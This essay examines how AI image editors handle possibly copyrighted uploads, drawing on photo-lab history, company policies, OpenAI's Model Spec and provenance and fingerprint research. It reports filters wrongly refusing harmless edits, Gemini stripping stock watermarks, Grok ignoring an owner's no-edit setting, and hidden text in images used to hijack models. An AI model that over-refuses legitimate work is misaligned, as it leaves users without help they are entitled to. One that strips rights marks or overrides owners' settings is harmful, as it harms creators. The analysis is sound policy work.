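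Consumerist's *Walmart Spoils Memorial Service Because They Think My Photos Look Too Professional* (2011) describes how a woman named Jessica ordered prints for the memorial service of a friend who had been a professional photographer. The friend's husband, also a photographer, had emailed her some of the pictures for that purpose. Jessica ticked a box on Walmart's website to confirm that she had permission, and paid. Walmart made the prints, then refused to hand them over without a written release. Staff even withheld a casual snapshot because they thought it looked professional. Some of the other pictures were studio portraits from the 1970s, and she had no obvious way to get releases for them.

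These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often labs made such mistakes. But they show why a polished picture is weak evidence of infringement, because good amateurs take polished pictures and professionals give their pictures to friends. The checks didn't reliably catch even clearly marked work. When Professional Photographers of America sent people into shops with such work, the shops refused to copy it only about three-quarters of the time, a spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor.

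A release from the photographer is much better evidence, and some studios provide one. Lifetouch's *Copy Authorization Form* lets the holder take digital images from a particular portrait session to a lab, website, retoucher or digital artist, who may reproduce and modify them for the customer's lawful purposes. That wording could plausibly cover an AI editing service. A family could show the form to a print clerk, but most editing services have no one to look at it.

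Walmart may since have stopped asking about most photos. PetaPixel's *Walmart Telling Photo Lab Employees NOT to Ask for Proof of Copyright* (2020) reports that in May 2020 the company told photo staff to stop asking customers about copyright, even when a picture looked professional. The article relied on an anonymous employee and a Reddit post, and Walmart had not replied to questions. The employee said that most customers had abandoned their orders when a copyright message appeared on the shop's screens. A May 2026 version of Walmart's terms, recorded in ConductAtlas' *Photo Center Copyright Release Requirement*, still lets it demand a signed release for photographs that are "signed, stamped, or otherwise identified" as copyrighted. This condition is closer to the facts of *Olan Mills* than a clerk's judgment that a photo looks professional.

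Automation also reduced the legal pressure. Wolk had sued Kodak as well as Photobucket, because Kodak printed pictures that Photobucket's users sent it. The court held that Kodak was not directly liable because no employee took part in the copying. Goldman called the ruling unexpected, given the old assumption about photo labs, and noted that Wolk had not argued that Kodak was liable for its customers' infringement.

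Printers cannot always be sure that the hosting safe harbour will protect them. CafePress prints users' pictures on products such as T-shirts that other people can buy, and its upload process automatically deleted copyright metadata. The court refused to grant it the safe harbour without a trial, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Gardner v. CafePress, Inc* (2014). The unresolved questions included whether deleting the metadata had interfered with standard protective measures and whether CafePress had profited directly from the infringement.

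### Adobe's rules for generating and for selling

Adobe sets stricter rules for images uploaded to its generative features than for images opened in Photoshop. Its generative AI guidelines, last updated in May 2026, prohibit users from creating, uploading or sharing content that violates other people's rights. Under the guidelines, this may include "uploading an input or reference image that includes a third party's copyrighted content".

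Read alone, those words would stop a couple from uploading their wedding photo, or a designer from uploading a client's logo, even with permission. Adobe probably doesn't mean that, because the example illustrates a rule against violating rights, and uploading with permission doesn't violate any. A cautious user could still read them as a ban on most pictures made by someone else.

Adobe says it may use software or people to review prompts, uploads and results, and may disable the accounts of users who break the rules. It offers artists a form for reporting misuse, but it will not settle contract disputes between a user and someone else. Adobe's guidelines do not mention requiring users to confirm or prove their rights before an edit. Even so, users of Firefly, Adobe's family of image models, have complained that its filters block harmless requests.

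Asking users to confirm that they have the rights would give Adobe little evidence that they do, because a dishonest user can tick the box as easily as an honest one. Linn Photo's customers signed a similar statement, and the court disregarded it because the portraits contradicted it. Jessica ticked her box in good faith, but Walmart's staff didn't believe her. A confirmation can still remind honest users of the rule and help a company enforce its contract.

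Adobe requires more when someone wants to sell a picture through its stock library. Its *Intellectual property guidelines*, updated in June 2026, bar contributors from submitting pictures that contain logos, characters, copyrighted artwork, recognisable packaging or some famous buildings. They also bar work "heavily inspired" by something recognisable. For protected property, contributors need a signed release from its owner.

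Adobe's rules for AI-made pictures go further than copyright law. Contributors may not use prompts that name artists or fictional characters unless they have the legal rights, and Adobe advises anyone who is unsure not to submit the picture. It accepts work in a named artist's style only if that artist's copyrights have expired and no other rights apply.

The extra strictness makes sense for a shop, because one bad submission can cause trouble for many buyers. Adobe earns money from each licence, and a customer who puts the picture in an advertisement can't easily check where it came from. A contributor whose picture is wrongly refused loses one listing and can appeal. If an editing model applied the same rules to private edits, it would refuse to brighten a holiday photo because somebody in it was wearing a branded shirt.

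### Stock libraries that invite AI edits

Stock libraries also encourage customers to edit other people's pictures with AI, the practice illustrators on X objected to. iStock lets customers add, replace and remove objects in any photo or illustration in its creative library, the part of its catalogue intended for design and advertising. A $14.99 monthly plan includes unlimited changes, and iStock advertises $10,000 of legal protection per image. Getty Images offers similar tools, described in *Modify any creative image to make it your own with AI*, and Shutterstock opened about 700 million images to AI editing, according to TechRadar's *Shutterstock wants you to edit all of its stock photos*.

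Some stock libraries let customers use a picture with AI tools before paying for it. Adobe Stock's customers can see an AI edit before they license the original, according to Digital Camera World's *Adobe Stock now enables you to mass edit with AI*. At iStock, customers can use any eligible picture on the site to guide a new AI image, "even if you haven't licensed it".

This is possible because the library has a contract with the contributor and knows which picture the customer has chosen, so it can settle permission once for the whole collection. An unrelated editor that receives the same photo as an upload can't tell that permission was given. iStock is in the same position when customers upload pictures from elsewhere, and its instructions simply require them to own the image.

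Juniper (2026), in *"Always AI-free" says iStock*, criticised the company for promising pictures made by humans and then urging customers to alter them with AI. Her complaint is about how iStock presents the pictures, so it applies even when customers have a licence to edit them.

### A tool or a hired illustrator

People who see an editing model as a tool can point to decades of ordinary photo editing. Someone who wants a fire extinguisher removed from a wedding photo can paint over it in Photoshop or type a sentence into an editing model. The results may look almost identical, and the photographer has the same rights either way, so it is hard to see why only the person using the model should have to prove permission.

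The Kodak ruling supports this view because it treated an automated service as something the customer operates. Goldman liked the result but doubted the reasoning, since Kodak's system ran without human involvement only because its engineers had designed it that way. The objection is stronger for an editing model, which alters the pictures it receives rather than just printing them.

Automation has not always protected companies. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, which streamed broadcast television to subscribers through an automated system, because of its "overwhelming likeness" to a cable company. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that this was deciding guilt by resemblance. A court could apply the same reasoning to a service that closely resembles a commercial illustrator.

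That resemblance is clearest when the user asks for a new picture. Suppose someone uploads a drawing of a comic heroine and types "show her fighting a dragon". The user has supplied the character and a five-word idea, and the model has to produce the dragon, the pose, the setting and the lighting. A freelance illustrator who did this for a fee would be making the adaptation herself.

Clients can also expect some care from the people they hire. In a case reported in 2001, a design firm had copied photographs from an antiques encyclopedia while building a client's website. An English court held that the firm's contract included an implied duty to take reasonable care not to knowingly copy other people's material. The firm had found those photographs itself, whereas an upload is like a client bringing the picture, and an illustrator would often have to take the client's word that they may use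 it.

An illustrator usually knows who the client is and what the picture is for, and she can ask for a contract before starting. An editing model often receives only a file and a short instruction, so its position is closer to that of a print shop clerk, although the clerk can also ask to see a driving licence.

So the illustrator comparison is a good reason for a company to take responsibility for what its model adds, such as a famous character that the user neither uploaded nor requested. It doesn't justify demanding proof of ownership for every upload, because doing more of the drawing gives the model no more information about whether the user has permission. Whether the model is compared to an illustrator or a print clerk, it should still consider what the user says. Either worker has reason enough to decline a job if the customer says he plans to sell another photographer's picture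 as his own.

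## What AI companies tell their image models to do, and what the products have done

AI companies generally ban people from infringing copyright with their image tools, but few tell the model what to do with an upload that may belong to someone else. OpenAI goes further than most in its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The rules favour making the edit, and the model should assume that users have the rights to what they provide. OpenAI relies on other measures to catch misuse.

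The products have been less consistent than the rules. Some have blocked prompts that name an artist or a character but accepted pictures that show the artist's work or the character.

### Two rules in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's newest Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The quotations below come from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), so some of the wording may have changed.

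OpenAI requires the model to respect creators' work and rights while still trying to help the user, and it gives two examples. If a user asks for the lyrics of a song that is still in copyright, the model should decline to print them in full and offer to discuss the song's themes. If a user asks for a news article behind a paywall, the model should decline to get around the paywall. Both examples involve a user who wants the model to supply the work, so they don't cover a user who already has the work and wants it changed.

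A separate rule, the transformation rule, lets the model carry out limited requests to transform or analyse restricted content that the user has provided. Restricted content is material that OpenAI otherwise tells the model not to generate, such as instructions for making weapons and private information about people. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should make the spreadsheet, but it should not look for private phone numbers itself.

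The model should also "assume that the user has the rights and permissions to provide the content". OpenAI bases this assumption on its terms of use, which forbid customers to violate other people's rights. It handles misuse outside the model, for example by blocking specific requests, monitoring for unusual activity and responding to reports of unauthorised content. OpenAI reasons that the model will often lack the context to decide.

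### Applying both rules to an uploaded picture

A couple might upload a wedding photo with a studio's name in the corner and ask for brighter colours. Under the transformation rule, the model should assume that they are allowed to provide the photo and should brighten it. If it followed only the creators' rule, it might decline because the studio probably owns the copyright.

The layout of the Model Spec suggests that the transformation rule should override the creators' rule. OpenAI puts the creators' rule under the heading "Restricted content", and the transformation rule is an exception to the restrictions under that heading. If so, the model should treat pictures much as it treats lyrics. It would decline to print a whole song on request but could translate lyrics the user pasted in.

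However, the transformation rule "does not override any policies other than those on restricted or sensitive content". Someone who regards copyright as a matter for OpenAI's other policies, such as its terms of use, could argue that the rule does not cover it. The two rules would then conflict. Both have OpenAI's highest level of authority, "root", and the model should "default to inaction" when root-level principles conflict. On this reading, the model would have to leave the wedding photo unchanged.

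That result would be hard to reconcile with the instruction to assume that users have the rights to what they provide. The instruction would have little purpose if doubt about those rights led to a refusal, so the exception is the better reading for an ordinary retouch. A team writing its own rules could avoid the problem by stating which rule applies to uploads and adding an example with a picture. OpenAI illustrates the creators' rule and the transformation rule only with text and documents. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have such obvious answers that they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases.

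Under OpenAI's exception, the model should output only material drawn from the user's input, without adding new disallowed content. Brightening or cropping a photo qualifies. If a user uploads a drawing of a comic heroine and asks to see her fighting a dragon, the model has to draw a new picture of a protected character, which goes well beyond the translating, summarising and formatting that OpenAI lists. Removing a watermark is harder to classify, because the model adds no character or scene but has to invent whatever was behind the mark, and the edit removes rights information.

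OpenAI gives two reasons for the exception, and only the first applies well to copyright. The first is that many simpler tools can also translate or reformat content. This is true of pictures too, since Photoshop can brighten the wedding photo. The second is that transforming content adds little risk when the user already has it. This makes sense for dangerous information, where most of the harm comes from getting access. But copyright harm often comes later, when someone uses the original to make an altered copy and then publishes or sells it.

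### When the user's purpose is unclear

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should usually not ask about a user's intent solely to decide whether to refuse or comply. If a request is ambiguous and has a reasonable, permitted interpretation, the model should assume good intentions. In OpenAI's example, a user types only "legal insider trading", and the model should explain how company insiders can lawfully trade their own shares rather than assume the user wants to break the law.

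For an upload, this means the model should not respond to "make the background blue" by asking whether the user plans to sell the result. An honest user would have to justify an ordinary edit because of the question, and the model could not check the answer.

The rule has a drawback, because purpose often decides whether the use of a picture is lawful. But the model may still ask questions that help it do the job, such as which figure to keep or what size the print will be. It may also act on what the user volunteers. If the user says he wants the signature removed so that he can sell another artist's illustration as his own, he has made his purpose clear. The Model Spec treats clear evidence of illicit intent as a reason for the model to be more cautious, even about a request it would normally accept.

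When someone asks for prohibited help with a permissible goal, the model should decline that help and suggest another way to reach the goal. In OpenAI's example, a patient wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to copy the signature and offer help with an appeal or with contacting the hospital's billing department. Similarly, if a user wants a stock photo without its watermark for a poster, the model could help them find the licensed version or make a new picture.

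Under an OpenAI rule, text inside an uploaded picture has no authority over the model by default. The company introduced it mainly to stop people from using hidden text to take control of a model, but the rule also applies to a caption such as "Do not edit". The model should treat the caption as information, so an artist cannot block an edit just by writing on the picture. The model can still take the words as evidence of what she allows.

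The Model Spec also says that if local law requires the model to leave out content that OpenAI's own limits allow, the model must tell the user what kind of content is missing and why. So if a court in one country ordered OpenAI to stop producing a certain superhero, the model should not replace him with a generic figure without telling the user.

### OpenAI's rules for users

OpenAI's product policies put the responsibility on users. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* refers them to OpenAI's terms of use, which prohibit using other people's intellectual property in ways that violate their rights. This rule is narrower than a ban on uploading protected works, because a licensed edit or a lawful parody violates nobody's rights. It is also clearer than Adobe's guidelines, which list a reference image containing copyrighted content as an example of a possible violation.

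OpenAI says in its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, that it assumes "the very best" of its users but may cut off those who break its rules or get around its safeguards. It adds that its rules don't replace legal requirements. A completed edit is therefore not proof that the edit was lawful.

*Image generation*, a guide from OpenAI's training site, suggests that users who are in doubt ask for a "generic" or "ownable" design instead of imitating a particular brand, product or artwork. This advice is more useful to someone who needs a new picture of a running shoe than to someone who wants to edit a particular photo.

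OpenAI has required more from users when an upload shows a person. Users of Sora, its video app, could upload pictures of people only after attesting that those people had consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. For copyright, the Model Spec tells the model to assume the user has permission, without requiring a statement for each upload. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

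### Living artists and the case for fewer refusals

OpenAI added an image generator to its GPT-4o model in March 2025, and users immediately used it to turn photos and memes into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI had added a refusal for requests to imitate a living artist's style, but a spokesperson told The Verge, as quoted by techyes, that the company still allowed "broader studio styles".

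A studio's style is hard to separate from the people who shaped it. Hayao Miyazaki, Ghibli's best-known director, was alive when OpenAI made this distinction, so a user could ask for much the same look by naming the studio instead of him. ChatGPT also applied the distinction inconsistently. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI blocked artists' names in prompts but that ChatGPT sometimes blocked requests for Ghibli's style too.

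This refusal goes further than copyright, which ordinarily does not protect style. But blocking artists' names does not stop a user from uploading an artist's drawing and asking for another picture "like this", so OpenAI's published approach was stricter about naming an artist than about uploading one of the artist's pictures.

Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the company's wider thinking in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. In her summary, quoted by Willison (2025), she says OpenAI was giving up "blanket refusals" on sensitive subjects and would focus on preventing real-world harm. She argued that AI company employees should not decide what everyone else may create.

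One of Jang's examples was the swastika. Banning it completely could block educational and cultural uses, so OpenAI was working on better ways to identify and refuse harmful ones. It chose stronger protections for people under 18. Jang said more precise technical controls had helped make the permissive policies possible, and rejected the idea that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards.

Jang's argument applies well to a film critic who wants a still brightened for a review, because a ban on protected stills would stop the critic for no good reason. It is weaker when a stranger wants to sell an illustrator's work, because the user benefits from the extra freedom while any harm falls on the illustrator. Jang's approach also depends on telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and OpenAI says in the Model Spec that the model often can't do this for rights in uploaded material. OpenAI therefore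 has to rely more on the safety checks around the model.

Some users still found the checks too strict. In *The guardrail restrictions are making ChatGPT’s image-generation tools almost useless*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user asked for a system that could better recognise legitimate edits, especially of users' own designs. The user also thought that making private pictures of a famous character was very different from selling them, and that anyone who sold them should be legally responsible. The complaint is about the kind of mistake Jang wanted to reduce, but a single complaint can't show how often ChatGPT wrongly refuses edits.

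### What other companies have published

Other companies mostly set rules for the user. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 bans generating or distributing content that violates intellectual property rights, although Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. In its general terms, Google also asks people who upload content to make sure they have the necessary rights. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 bans violations of copyright and trademark law.

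Midjourney's terms in 2025 banned users from trying to violate other people's intellectual property rights. The company also warned that if a user knowingly infringed and this cost it money, it would try to recover the money from that user. This fits its defence against Disney and Universal, in which it says that any infringement is by its users.

Such terms give a company grounds to close an account, but they don't specify whether a model should edit a particular picture. A user can also break them without giving the model any sign of it. And they can't bind an artist whose picture someone else uploads, because she never agreed to them.

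Anthropic does address its Claude models directly. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it asks Claude to care about creators' rights and not help infringe them, while recognising that most engagement with existing works can be legitimate, including analysis, brief quotation and parody. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. Anthropic's approach leaves Claude more to judge when a user uploads a work. It does not include OpenAI's instruction to assume that the user has the rights, but its examples of legitimate use would help the film critic.

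The German company Black Forest Labs lets people download some of its models and run them on their own computers. One of these is FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], an editing model released in June 2025. Its non-commercial licence requires users to filter for unlawful or infringing content or review the outputs before distributing them. Black Forest Labs cannot monitor each edit as OpenAI can, so these checks depend largely on the person running the model.

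### Gemini and the stock-photo watermarks

In March 2025, users discovered that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash could remove watermarks from pictures, including those of stock agencies, and fill in what had probably been behind them. TechCrunch reported that the model had trouble with some semi-transparent watermarks and with watermarks that covered much of a picture. Google had labelled the image feature experimental and offered it through its developer tools.

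Google responded that using its AI tools to infringe copyright broke its terms, and that it was monitoring the experimental release. Those terms made infringement the user's responsibility, but the model carried out an instruction that gave some, though not conclusive, evidence of infringement. A request to clean up a stock preview deserves more suspicion than a request to change its background.

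Google's model also put an invisible mark called SynthID into its pictures. An edited stock photo could therefore lose the agency's mark and carry Google's instead. SynthID can help someone discover that AI made or changed a picture, but it does not identify the owner of the original.

TechCrunch contrasted Gemini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which declined to remove watermarks. Both models objected to the request, but their refusals are weaker evidence than they may appear because neither could have made the edit as Gemini did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could examine pictures but had no image generator, and GPT-4o did not get its own until about a week later. A fair comparison would give the same pictures and instructions to models that can all make the edit.

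Newer models have since surpassed all three. Google released a new editing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, in August 2025 and has continued to update its image tools. The March tests covered one experimental model, so they don't establish whether Google's current models remove watermarks.

### Disney characters in words and in pictures

Disney wrote to Google in December 2025 to complain that Google's AI tools were producing Disney characters. By February 2026, Google was blocking many text requests for those characters, but reporters found that Gemini still accepted uploaded photos of them.

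A filter that looks only for characters' names would produce this result, because a user can upload a picture of Elsa and type "put her on a skateboard". To catch that request, a company would need to check the upload, alone or together with the instruction, or check the finished picture. The reporters' results don't show which checks Google was using or whether it had deliberately treated uploads differently.

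Accepting such uploads can be reasonable. A parent may want to brighten a holiday photo in which a child stands beside someone dressed as Mickey Mouse, and a teacher may want to label a frame from a film. Blocking every picture of a Disney character would stop both. Making a new scene for the same character raises a much stronger copyright concern. Google would therefore learn most from testing whether its model distinguishes edits like these from requests for new scenes, rather than whether it accepts the file.

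Permission can also differ between companies. In the same month that Disney wrote to Google, it announced an agreement to let OpenAI's Sora use more than 200 of its characters. The same picture of one of those characters could then have been part of a licensed use at OpenAI and an unlicensed one at Google. OpenAI withdrew Sora, the main product covered by the announced agreement, in April 2026.

Google can change its filters without announcing it, so the February result may no longer hold. It is still a useful warning about companies responding to complaints by blocking names. A name filter is quick to add and easy to demonstrate to a rights holder, but users of an editing model can also upload a protected image without naming what it shows.

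### Stated rules and observed behaviour

The observations below come from news reports, a lawsuit and individual tests, not systematic testing. Some rules are also newer than the behaviour they are compared with, so a mismatch does not always mean that a company broke its own rule.

| Company | Stated rule | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Respect creators' rights, but assume that users have the rights to content they provide (OpenAI, October 2025) | GPT-4o declined to remove watermarks before it had its own image generator (March 2025) |
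| OpenAI | Refuse the styles of individual living artists, but allow studio styles (techyes, March 2025) | ChatGPT sometimes blocked requests for Studio Ghibli's style (The Decoder, March 2025) |
| Google | Do not generate or distribute content that violates intellectual property rights (December 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash removed stock agencies' watermarks (March 2025) |
| Google | The same policy (December 2024) | Gemini blocked many text requests for Disney characters but accepted uploaded photos of them (February 2026) |
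| Anthropic | Claude should not help infringe creators' rights, but most engagement with existing works can be legitimate (January 2026) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could not generate images, declined to remove watermarks (March 2025) |
| Midjourney | Users must not try to violate intellectual property rights (2025) | Disney and Universal's complaint showed outputs with Darth Vader, Shrek and other characters (June 2025) |
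| xAI | Users must not violate copyright or trademark law (January 2025) | Grok still edited a picture whose owner had turned on X's setting against edits (March 2026) |

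## Reading the evidence in the image and the request

A provider that wants its model to treat some uploads differently has to work from the file, the instruction and perhaps some account details. Several clues can suggest that the picture is someone else's work, but most only help to show who made it. Few show whether the user has permission or whether the use requires it. A wedding photographer's file often contains her name and copyright notice, and these are the same whether she or someone else uploads it.

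### Watermarks, signatures and notices

Software can look for visible marks in two ways. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns lettering in the picture into text, which a program can search for "copyright", "©" or the name of a stock agency. OCR works better on printed notices than on a painter's scrawled initials. A company can also use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and answers in words, to check for a watermark or signature.

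A signature in the corner of a picture suggests who made it. A stock agency's preview watermark suggests that the user hasn't paid, so it is one of the few marks that help show whether the user has permission. A meme site's logo may only show where somebody saved the picture.

Visible marks such as signatures are easy to remove or fake, which is why Walgreens did not accept Bill Wolfson's signature on his photo of two berries as evidence that the photo was his. A name is more useful if the provider can compare it with the name on the user's account, although many artists sign with a pseudonym.

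Models don't reliably act on copyright notices, even ones printed in the image. In *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 12 vision-language models images of text from books, news articles, song lyrics and software manuals, and asked the models to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate it. When the image included the work's original copyright notice, Claude 3.7's average refusal rate rose from 7% to 20%, but GPT-4o's stayed at 62% and Gemini 2.0's stayed below 1%.

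The figures come from older models processing text, so they may not apply to current models processing illustrations. Refusal is also a crude measure for editing, because brightening a picture can be appropriate even when the model has read the notice correctly.

### Metadata and content credentials

An image file can hold information that doesn't appear in the picture. Many photographers use the IPTC fields, which are standard labels for the creator's name, a copyright notice and terms of use. Software can read these fields instantly, but anyone can edit them because no digital signature protects them. Many websites strip them from uploaded pictures, and a screenshot doesn't copy them.

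Content credentials are meant to make the record of a picture's history harder to falsify. The standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera or program attaches a list of statements about how the picture was made and edited, then signs the list cryptographically. If someone later changes a part of the file that the signature covers, checking software should report that the signature no longer matches.

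A valid credential is still limited evidence of ownership. It shows that whoever controls the signing key vouched for the statements in the credential. The signer may be a camera or an editing program, and a camera's signature doesn't show who took the picture or whether an employer owns the copyright. People can also add credentials to an existing picture, so a copyist with a signing certificate could sign someone else's drawing. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the information in a credential is only as trustworthy as the signer.

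The checks can be unreliable. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking tool still accepted the signature while another rejected it. The researchers could also replace a credential's timestamp without detection, so credentials are poor evidence of who had a picture first.

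Most uploads will have no credentials, because creators have to opt in and because screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove the data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore describes credentials as evidence when present and "silent when absent". A provider that treated missing credentials as suspicious would suspect almost every ordinary personal photo.

An invisible watermark can help recover lost credentials. Software hides a key in the pixels, and a checking service reads the key and looks up the original record. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni tested one such system, TrustMark, in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026). TrustMark's detectors reported a mark in 6% to 15% of unmarked pictures, depending on the version, but checking for a particular expected key produced no false matches in 85 pictures. AI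 editing may also damage the mark, and *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends using such edits to stress-test any signal hidden in the pixels.

Both IPTC fields and content credentials can include a "do not train" tag, which covers AI training but not editing. C2PA's original set of tags also included one for AI inference (running a trained model on the file), which would seem to cover editing. Even that tag doesn't identify the user, because an illustrator who adds it to all her files will also send it when she uploads her own work.

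### How fingerprint matching works

If the metadata is gone, software may still recognise the picture by its fingerprint, a compact code computed from the image. Rights holders put the fingerprints of their works in a registry, and the provider compares each upload's fingerprint with those in the registry.

A perceptual hash is the simplest kind of fingerprint. *MONET* (2026), which describes the making of a large image dataset, used a common version called pHash to find duplicates:

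1. The software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the small picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail.
3. It keeps the 64 numbers that describe the broadest patterns.
4. It writes 1 for each number above the median and 0 for the others, which gives a code of 64 bits.

The software compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ. If every bit were random, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 bits. In *MONET*, pictures that differed in two bits looked the same, and a difference of four bits still indicated the same image with slight changes in resolution or colour. At larger differences, the method began to pair unrelated pictures with similar layouts.

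This method fails on cropped pictures because the remaining part expands to fill the whole 32-by-32 grid, which shifts all the broad patterns. Restyling a picture as a watercolour may keep most of the bits if the light and dark areas stay in place, but turning a daytime scene into night may change many of them.

A learned fingerprint, or embedding, handles cropping much better. A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers, 512 of them in a common version of the copy detector SSCD. During training, the network learns to give similar lists to altered copies of the same picture, including cropped ones, and dissimilar lists to different pictures.

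Software usually compares two lists by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The software multiplies the entries in the same position, adds the results and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. With two numbers per list, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0. The company counts the pictures as a match if their score is above a threshold it chooses.

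### How accurate the matches are

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested fingerprints on a registry of about 99,000 pictures, mostly product photos. They altered 2,000 of these pictures in 35 ways and searched for the originals. They also changed 1% to 25% of the area of some pictures, for instance by pasting in part of another photo. The table compares PDQ, a perceptual hash developed by Meta, with SSCD and with DINOv2-S, a general-purpose image network.

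| Fingerprint | Copies detected across all 35 alterations | Original ranked first after a crop to 70% of each side | Original ranked first after a partial edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 49.5% | 0% | 74.6% |
| DINOv2-S | 61.2% | 91% | 93.4% |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 98% | 97.9% |

The first column uses a strict threshold that allows one false match in ten million comparisons. The best method in the benchmark, a copy detector that won a 2021 competition, reached 75.5%. The other two columns count any search that ranks the original first, even if its score is too low to count as a match. When an edit covered a quarter of the picture, SSCD's score stayed above a slightly looser threshold in only 33% of cases. For pictures placed inside a screenshot, even the best method found the original only 18% of the time.

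None of the 35 alterations repaints the picture in another style, so these figures don't show how well fingerprints survive restyling. According to *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026), SSCD can miss fine differences in layout or style. In one example, its three best candidates scored 0.386, 0.352 and 0.342, too close together for a threshold to separate them easily. A provider can avoid part of this problem by checking the upload before its own model restyles it.

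Whole-picture scores also measure partial copying poorly. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) found them unreliable for measuring how much was reused in pictures that contained half or a quarter of another image. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *AMCR* that averaging over the whole picture can hide a small logo. They suggest comparing regions instead, but their method needs a reference image of the protected work.

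False matches become more common as the registry grows. The expected number per unregistered upload is the registry's size multiplied by the false-match rate for one comparison. With 99,000 pictures and a rate of one in ten million, that is about one false match per hundred uploads. With ten million pictures at the same rate, it is one per upload. Returning to one per hundred would require a rate of one in a billion, which was too low for the benchmark to test.

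Similar designs cause many of these errors, such as the same artwork reused on different phone cases in the product catalogue. When the researchers counted such variants as separate works, they had to raise the threshold so far that the better methods detected only about 17% to 24% of altered copies.

People can also fool the software deliberately. The researchers hid every test picture from SSCD by changing each pixel by at most 2 of its 256 brightness levels, a change people can't see. Changes of up to 4 levels made 60% of unrelated pictures match a chosen registered work. A troublemaker could use this to make someone else's unrelated picture look copied. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints useful for manual investigations but not for high-confidence automatic decisions.

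Even a correct match shows only that the upload resembles a registered picture. If an artist registers her drawing and later uploads it, the upload will match perfectly. The registry would need to record permission too, for instance by linking the drawing to her account or to the customers who have licensed it.

### Reverse image search

Reverse image search applies similar matching to pictures on the public web. Its advantage is the text around each match, which may come from a photographer's portfolio, a stock agency's sales page or a museum's note that a painting is in the public domain. A sales page can show which uses need a licence, but not whether this user has bought one.

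Image search results are weaker evidence when a picture has spread widely. The first page listed may belong to someone who reposted it, and the earliest date the search engine has recorded may be later than the first publication. A search for a new drawing may return nothing, whether the user made it or copied it from a private page. Searching also takes time and may send a user's private photo to another company.

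### Famous subjects and polished pictures

Vision-language models can recognise famous characters without a registry, but they also flag lookalikes. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven models on Spider-Man, Batman, Iron Man, Superman and Super Mario. The test included lookalikes, which resembled the characters but which human reviewers had judged to be different. GPT-4o identified every genuine Spider-Man, but when it was given no examples, 57% of the pictures it labelled as Spider-Man were lookalikes.

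A larger test included less famous subjects. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, gave 14 vision-language models 14,809 pictures and asked whether each showed a fictional character, celebrity or commercial logo. The best model was right 67.7% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 53.5%. When the best model correctly detected a subject, it also got the name right in 89.6% of cases.

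Recognising a character helps identify the company that owns it, but not the person who drew this particular picture. Fan art can involve rights in both the character and the drawing.

If the model recognises an uploaded image as an old painting, a rights problem is often less likely. But this depends on the model identifying the painting correctly, and *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* (2025) found that vision-language models were unreliable at naming the painters of real paintings.

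A professional look is as weak a signal for a model as it was for photo lab staff. Amateurs can now make polished pictures with phone cameras and AI tools, and a bad scan or heavy compression can make a professional's work look amateur.

### What the request adds

The instruction is often more informative than the picture because it shows what the user wants to do. If a user uploads a signed illustration, a request to remove the signature and prepare the file for a print shop is much more suspicious than a question about which paints the artist used.

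A language model can sort requests by the type of edit, the stated purpose and any claim to ownership. Some of these details are stronger evidence than others. "This is my own drawing" is about as weak as a ticked box, but it still counts for something because honest users have reason to mention it. "I want to sell this artist's work as mine" is much stronger, because few people would invent a statement that counts against them.

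Most requests include no such statement. Users rarely explain why they want a blue background, and people who have been refused once may leave out the revealing detail next time. A request to remove a watermark is harder to disguise because the user has to tell the model what to remove.

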